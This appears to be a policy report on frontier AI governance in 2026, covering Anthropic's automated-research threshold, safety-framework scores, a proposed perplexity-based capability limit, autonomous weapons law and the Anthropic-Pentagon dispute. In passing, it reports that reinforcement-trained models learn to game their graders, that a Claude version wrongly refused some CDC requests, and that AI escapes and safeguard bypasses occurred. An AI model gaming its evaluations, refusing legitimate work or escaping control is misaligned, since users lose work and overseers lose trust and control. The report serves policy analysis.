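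In November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had shared extensive confidential data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution if fast progress is the danger, but it means the public can see METR's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.

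METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which is in the middle of that range, so the estimate can't establish whether the company had crossed it. If capabilities had previously grown ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example, the range would correspond to yearly gains from about 17-fold to 729-fold.

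Five days later, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had judged the day before that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the announcement was about the company's expected progress.

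The practical effect so far is modest. The policy requires a full external review when a significantly redacted risk report covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic has not yet said that any existing model is past it. Its promise to delay applies only if it is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It is unlikely to have that evidence while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength. Anthropic can therefore reach the last threshold in its policy and continue working, with better logs and more reports. The policy says only that Anthropic can't guarantee safety by itself with AI this advanced.

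Anthropic had also changed the threshold twice in the preceding months. In April it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. Mowshowitz expects that when any frontier laboratory crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way, it will modify the threshold. He regards this as a betrayal of the original idea of agreeing in advance on what would follow. The July change did make the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic then declared it met within four months, before it had a model that clearly qualified. A company intent on avoiding the threshold would be unlikely to do that.

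### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI compared the frameworks of all twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each, giving supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with every score. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

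They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy much from one another and from other industries without new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, which fits with Anthropic's trouble measuring automated research.

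Three of the weak points are relevant to superintelligence. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. For loss of control, they typically described open research questions instead of the safeguards the criteria required. For important steps such as a pause, most used phrases like "may consider" and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

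Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promise, which may be more or less than what the companies do, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Their criteria adapt a scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders, so a low score partly means that a company does things differently from SaferAI. The study also came out before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, adding regular risk reports and dropping the unconditional pause.

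The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published broader grades at about the same time, in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall mark, a C+, and no company got more than a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute is not neutral, because it wants superintelligence prohibited, but its low grades match what the frameworks contain.

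### The missing risk tolerance

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. This may be the most important way they depart from established practice, since the rest of the risk-management process depends on that tolerance.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the unsolved problems for frontier AI at each step of the standard risk-management cycle. It sorts them into three types: those on which experts disagree, those where AI safety practice departs from established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it properly. In established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable during planning, before it has any results. The paper gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal.

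A frontier developer usually starts with a capability instead. It decides which abilities would be alarming and which safeguards should follow, then judges at the end whether the remaining risk is acceptable, often in words such as "severe" or "low". Scope is also hard to define, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use, whereas the maker of a medical device begins by writing down what the device is for. An AI developer therefore also has to think through how people might misuse its model, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not do this systematically. Their co-author Henry Papadatos of SaferAI also worked on the study of the twelve frameworks, so the two papers are not wholly independent.

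Suppose a developer's stated risk tolerance is a 0.01 per cent chance each year that its model helps someone kill a million people, and it estimates the chance without safeguards at 2 per cent. The safeguards then have to remove 99.5 per cent of the risk. If tests suggest that they remove only 95 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.1 per cent, ten times the tolerance, and the developer does not release the model. A developer with no stated tolerance could get the same test results, call the remaining risk low and release the model, and outsiders could not show that it had broken a promise.

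The developers reply that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. In 2024 it dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and its thresholds because the science of testing was too immature to support one. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

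This reply has considerable merit. The expert panels described earlier gave very different odds for an AI catastrophe, and the 2 per cent in the example would be little better than a guess. A rule built on it would look more rigorous than it was. A company that wanted to release a model could also easily lower the estimate until the calculation allowed it.

But this objection applies to estimates, whereas a tolerance is a decision about how much danger to impose on other people. A company can make that decision before it can measure the danger, just as a town can settle on a 1 per cent flood risk before engineers have measured the actual risk. Anthropic has already done something harder. In February it judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", which seems to require some idea of how large the risks were. It could publish the probability ranges that "very low" and "low" stand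 for, as the British government does for its five likelihood bands. Even if the ranges were wide, readers would know whether the change from "very low" to "low" in August meant a slightly larger risk or one ten times as large.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate for the next stage. The frameworks contain no such provision. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

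The proposal keeps the if-then structure of a framework but applies it to overall ability, so it would not matter whether the first danger was a pathogen, a cyberattack or something nobody had listed. It also addresses the weakness that the companies' waivers share, because if every leading developer stopped at the same limit, none of them could cite a competitor as a reason to continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems open to the principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

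A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

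A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. At one in four the perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it keeps falling as models improve, so it should not saturate as quickly as an exam does.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

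The first objection was that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one of them can run a laboratory's experiments for a week without help. The second was that perplexity is easy to manipulate. To illustrate Kaplan's point, suppose a model that gives the correct word a probability of 50 per cent is changed to spread half of its total probability thinly over thousands of unlikely words. Its perplexity rises from 2 to about 4, which makes it look much weaker, but its most likely next word is the same and it is as capable as before.

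Kaplan's third objection is the most worrying. A limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, because this can make the model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. Models trained this way also learn to game whatever grades them, so the limit could leave developers with systems that are just as powerful but harder to trust.

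Perplexity also has no obvious human level. People don't normally assign a probability to each word before reading it, so anyone who wanted to limit how far AI exceeds human ability would first have to decide the human level some other way.

Computing power would be hard to use as a substitute. Kaplan wrote that recent progress has come more from better algorithms than from bigger training runs, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, the figure at which California's law begins to apply. A measure of how fast AI is speeding up research would be closer to what the developers fear. But Anthropic rewrote its threshold for this twice in 2026, and then needed a forecast to decide that the threshold had been met.

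## Why are autonomous weapons governed separately?

The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no threshold for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Most civilian AI law also leaves out such weapons. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence. When the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, it limited the panel to non-military matters.

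The rules for autonomous weapons come from the law of war, defence ministries, arms-control diplomacy and, in one bitterly disputed case, a supplier's contract.

### Why states kept weapons out of civilian AI law

The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so a European AI law that covered missiles would have faced a legal challenge. The preamble to the AI Act also states that international law is the more suitable framework for AI used with lethal force. In practice, the Act depends on technical documents that regulators can inspect, and few armies would disclose how a missile recognises a ship. Weapons also fit poorly under product-safety law, which aims to stop products from injuring people.

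The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a developer sells the same general-purpose model to banks and to an army, the Act still covers the model, and the developer keeps its duties on systemic risk. The Act does not cover the army's use of the model. If a civilian police force later uses the army's drone software, the Act applies to that use.

This division makes sense as long as the other body of law clearly addresses autonomy. States have argued for more than a decade about whether it does.

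### What the law of war requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon, including those invented after states wrote the rules. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. These duties fall on people, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand what it is likely to hit.

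That judgement depends as much on where the weapon is used as on the weapon itself. Suppose a weapon recognises 99 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a desert front with 90 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, it would attack about 89 military vehicles and probably no civilian ones. On a motorway with 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them military, it would attack about 10 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. The weapon is equally accurate in both places, but a commander could hardly defend using it on the motorway.

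Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to check whether it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

Weapons reviews are the closest thing in this field to a compulsory risk assessment, but each state reviews its own weapons. The protocol doesn't require states to share their reviews with anyone, and only a minority are known to conduct them systematically. Software makes reviews harder. A lawyer can expect an approved rifle to behave the same way next year, but a software update can change which objects a drone treats as targets.

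### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. "Appropriate" can mean that an officer decides where and when to release a weapon, and the weapon then finds its own targets.

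For a new drone that hunts tanks without further instructions, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
2. Engineers verify the hardware and software, and testers try the drone in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. It has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator.
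3. Before the drone enters service, senior officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They consider the test results, the training of operators, the safeguards against tampering and a further legal review.
4. After a significant change to the software, testers have to check the drone again.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior approvals. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior approvals, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

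On paper, the directive does better on the five tests than anything governments have written about loss of control. It defines the hazard, names the officials responsible and requires testing. But the Pentagon doesn't publish its approvals, so outsiders can't check much of this. A defence secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The department's attitude has changed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that discusses "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

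### The talks in Geneva

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people. Discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts has met since 2017. Every decision requires consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block it. The parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

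Votes in the UN General Assembly show where states stand, though they aren't binding. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The committee had passed resolutions on the subject in each of the three previous years, with between 156 and 164 votes in favour. The United States has changed its position the most, voting for the texts of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026.

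Before the CCW's Review Conference in November, seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called any mandate for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources".

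The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after a night of bargaining (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It stopped short of a protocol and gave the experts two years to draft "an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it is to be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. That is generous, but the experts must now write a text, whereas the earlier part of the process produced mostly discussion.

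### Is existing law enough?

Participants in the Geneva talks accept that the law applies to autonomous weapons, but they dispute whether the existing rules are definite enough for a machine that selects targets.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons say these weapons are not governed separately. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the conference, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In their view, the laws of war were written on the assumption that a person would make each judgement about a target. If a weapon selects the wrong target, the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer can all blame one another. A treaty would also give the lawyers who review weapons a common standard, whereas each state now applies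 its own.

Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Their case has some merit. General rules adapt to new technology better than a definition that engineers can design around, and a treaty would mostly restrain the countries that comply with it. A well-tested weapon might also hit fewer civilians than a frightened young soldier would. But that possibility is a better argument for testing than for letting each army run its own tests, and it has little bearing on weapons that nobody has tested well.

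The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use, and require human supervision. The motorway example shows why limits on area matter. In August The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a joint appeal for action. After the conference the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and three days later its president argued for human control before the UN Security Council (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

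Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, where one country can't stop them. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties made the weapons harder to defend in public, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would leave out the armies whose choices matter most for escalation, but it could still shape what smaller armies buy and what manufacturers want to be seen selling.

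### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, around the end of the Geneva talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

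According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

Xi and President Biden made a narrower and firmer promise earlier, in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise has no inspection system either, but the White House put it in its written account, so diplomats can quote it. For conventional weapons, a planner in 2026 has only Bessent's recollection, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on.

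### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued about human control, Anthropic tried to set some limits by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms for military users were looser than the public ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

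Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February 2026 he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

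Amodei refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department followed with formal letters dated 3 March. The next day its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

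#### The reasons on each side

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in combat without human supervision, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It objected to surveillance because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out much. Anthropic accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

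The Pentagon's basic objection was to a supplier having a say in lawful operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like hardware.

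In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer makes the wider case for the Pentagon, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it.

The sabotage claim looks weak, because the court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government backed away from the claim during the case. The worry about unexpected refusals has slightly more support. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military used a different version, but a refusal trained into a model could still matter in combat in a way that a contract clause could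 not.

#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic challenged the designation under a defence procurement law in the federal district court in San Francisco, and the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) notes that it did not receive the formal determination under the second law until 19 March, sixteen days after the date on the document.

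| Date in 2026 | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| April | The judge's earlier block on the wider government ban stays in force | The court refuses to pause the designation |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic and strikes down the designation | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

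In April, the Washington judges weighed financial harm to Anthropic against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. They accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and promised to move quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded the procurement law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. She thought the government's threat to use the Defense Production Act and its continued interest in Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, were hard to reconcile with a real fear of the company. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

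By contrast, the majority of the Washington court found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Henderson dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

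The two courts disagree partly because the laws differ and partly because they read the government's motives in opposite ways. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to the summary in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

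By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He bases his forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive, which is a short record. The designation that the Washington court upheld still stands. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

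#### What other developers accept

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not have them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also cited technical safeguards and its own cleared staff. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

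The two companies' terms sound alike but have quite different effects. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright. OpenAI's limit depends on what law and policy already require, and Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. If the Pentagon approved a weapon under the directive, Anthropic's clause would still forbid using Claude in it, while OpenAI's might not forbid using its model. OpenAI's safeguards could be more useful in practice if they let its staff see a problem, since Anthropic could not see how the military used its model.

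Other developers have also loosened their terms. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies that November, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Company terms are a poor substitute for a law because companies can change them quickly, and the Pentagon has now made the strictest ones expensive to keep.

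### Four risks for a planner

"Autonomous weapons" is too broad a category for one entry in a risk register, and the Delphi panel gave no separate estimate for these weapons. A defence planner would do better with four entries, since each risk has different causes and a different owner.

| Risk | Procedures that exist | What states are still only discussing |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or mistaken attacks | Law of war, weapons reviews, national testing and approval | A shared standard of human control |
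| Rapid escalation | Rules of engagement, hotlines | Limits on automatic responses between rivals |
| Spread to armed groups | Export controls, sanctions, counter-drone defences | Controls suited to software and ordinary drone parts |
| AI in nuclear command | National policies that reserve the decision for people | Limits on AI in warning and advice, and any way to verify them |

#### Unlawful or mistaken attacks

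Armies have the most experience with the risk of operators trusting automation too much. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon science panel later criticised how much operators had learned to trust the largely automatic system. A supervisor may have only seconds, and little information, to decide whether to overrule such a system. Testing and training can reduce this problem, which is why Directive 3000.09's detailed requirements for both matter.

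Much of the AI now used in war falls outside rules on autonomous weapons. Jamming cuts many drones in Ukraine off from their pilots, so manufacturers have added software that follows a target over the last stretch. The Pentagon classifies such a drone as semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the target. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza, even though they knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts. Either way, a human approved the strikes, so a treaty that covered only weapons without human approval would not apply to them.

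#### Rapid escalation

Two autonomous systems could each follow their rules correctly and still start a fight that neither government wanted. If rival patrol drones each returned fire within two seconds, they could exchange fifteen rounds of attacks in a minute, before an officer had worked out who shot first. Financial markets had a similar problem in May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out nearly a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss that day, and exchanges introduced stronger automatic halts, but rival armies have no equivalent body to halt them.

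A weapons review won't usually catch this, because reviewers examine one side's weapon at a time. War games can, if planners use them to test how opposing systems react to each other. After an earlier summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios. This is a start, but a telephone call takes longer than two seconds, so some delay would have to be built into the weapons themselves, which is difficult because neither army wants to be slower than the other.

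#### Spread to armed groups

Armed groups can already obtain drones. Islamic State dropped small bombs from modified commercial ones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Adding software that recognises people or vehicles takes much less industrial capacity than building a missile, and software is easy to copy. Export controls still help with advanced munitions and specialised sensors, but they can do little to restrict cameras, hobbyist processors and downloaded software.

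There is little evidence that groups have used weapons that select their own targets. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating that way. For a police force or an airport, the sensible preparation is much the same whether or not a drone has a pilot, except that jamming the radio link may not work against one without a pilot.

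#### AI in nuclear command

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. American law has since made it policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring people to act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi also deals with the decision to launch.

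AI could do harm before anyone decides to launch a nuclear weapon. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An AI system that combined several sources into one confident warning might give a future officer less reason to doubt a false alarm, even though a president would still make the final decision. Human control over the launch therefore addresses only part of the risk. States could require that warning officers see the separate raw signals as well as the AI's conclusion. Each nuclear power could adopt this modest rule without a treaty.

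## What do other companies, investors and insurers do?

Most companies use AI built by others and do not train frontier models or buy weapons. Their managers decide which of the AI's risks are worth spending money on. The best direct evidence of how often they act on these risks comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Organisations reported which of 15 AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating.

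### Risks that companies name and risks they act on

About 500 organisations answered the survey between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*. None of the responses came from China. The table shows six of the 15 risks in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The gap is the difference between the two shares in percentage points, and the ratio is the second share divided by the first.

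| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 85% |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | 66% |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 | 50% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 | 71% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 1 | 75% |

Companies deal with inaccuracy almost as often as they name it as a risk, which makes sense because a chatbot's wrong answer can lose a customer the same day. The gap between naming a risk and dealing with it, in percentage points, is widest for autonomous or unintended system actions, out of all 15 risks. This category is the closest to loss of control, but it would also include an AI agent deleting the wrong folder. It was new in this round, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

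The 15 risks do not include superintelligence or autonomous weapons. A company worried about either might have ticked "national security", "physical safety" or nothing.

The ratios are less reliable where the percentages are small. Four per cent of 500 organisations is about 20 and 3 per cent is about 15, so a few different answers would change the ratio considerably. With rounding alone, the true ratio for political stability could be anywhere from 56 to 100 per cent.

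It is also tempting to conclude from the 66 per cent ratio that two thirds of the companies worried about unintended actions are doing something about them. The figures don't show this, because they don't reveal whether the same companies gave both answers. If *r* per cent of companies consider a risk relevant and *m* per cent mitigate it, the share of worried companies that act is somewhere between

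max(0, *r* + *m* − 100) / *r* and min(*r*, *m*) / *r*.

For unintended actions, that is from 0 to 66 per cent. For inaccuracy, the two groups are so large that they must overlap, so the range is 61 to 96 per cent. In the 2024 round, for example, 9 per cent of respondents were mitigating risks to physical safety, but only 6 per cent considered those risks relevant. Presumably some companies act because a customer or a regulator insists.

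Respondents also interpreted "actively mitigated" for themselves, so a bank that restricts what its AI agents can access and a bank that has asked its staff to be careful could both tick the box. The survey's other answers help a little, because they are relevant to three of the five tests.

- **Ownership.** Only 5 per cent of organisations had no department primarily responsible for AI governance, down from 9 per cent a year earlier. Information security was the most common owner, at 21 per cent. But this is an owner for AI in general, and nobody may be answering for a particular risk.
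- **Money.** Of the companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41 per cent expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with exactly $30 billion, $25 million is 0.08 per cent of revenue.
- **Testing.** The survey has no direct measure of this, though real incidents are a rough substitute. Eight per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in each round. The share that rated their response to incidents "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 per cent, and "good" fell from 39 to 24 per cent. If only the companies with incidents answered, the latest ratings come from about 40 of them, so part of the fall could be noise.

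The answers also predate the AI companies' disclosures of the escapes and cyberattacks of summer 2026, so the figures in both columns may have risen since. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) observes that failures have worse consequences as AI systems trigger actions and interact with other systems. If so, the widest gap is in the category where the consequences of mistakes are getting worse.

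### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must tell investors what could go wrong before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. A word count published with *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's when Meta went public.

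Many of the risk pages in Anthropic's SEC filing cover ordinary problems, such as keeping key staff and finding enough computing power. A more unusual passage is quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It added that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have already got round them.

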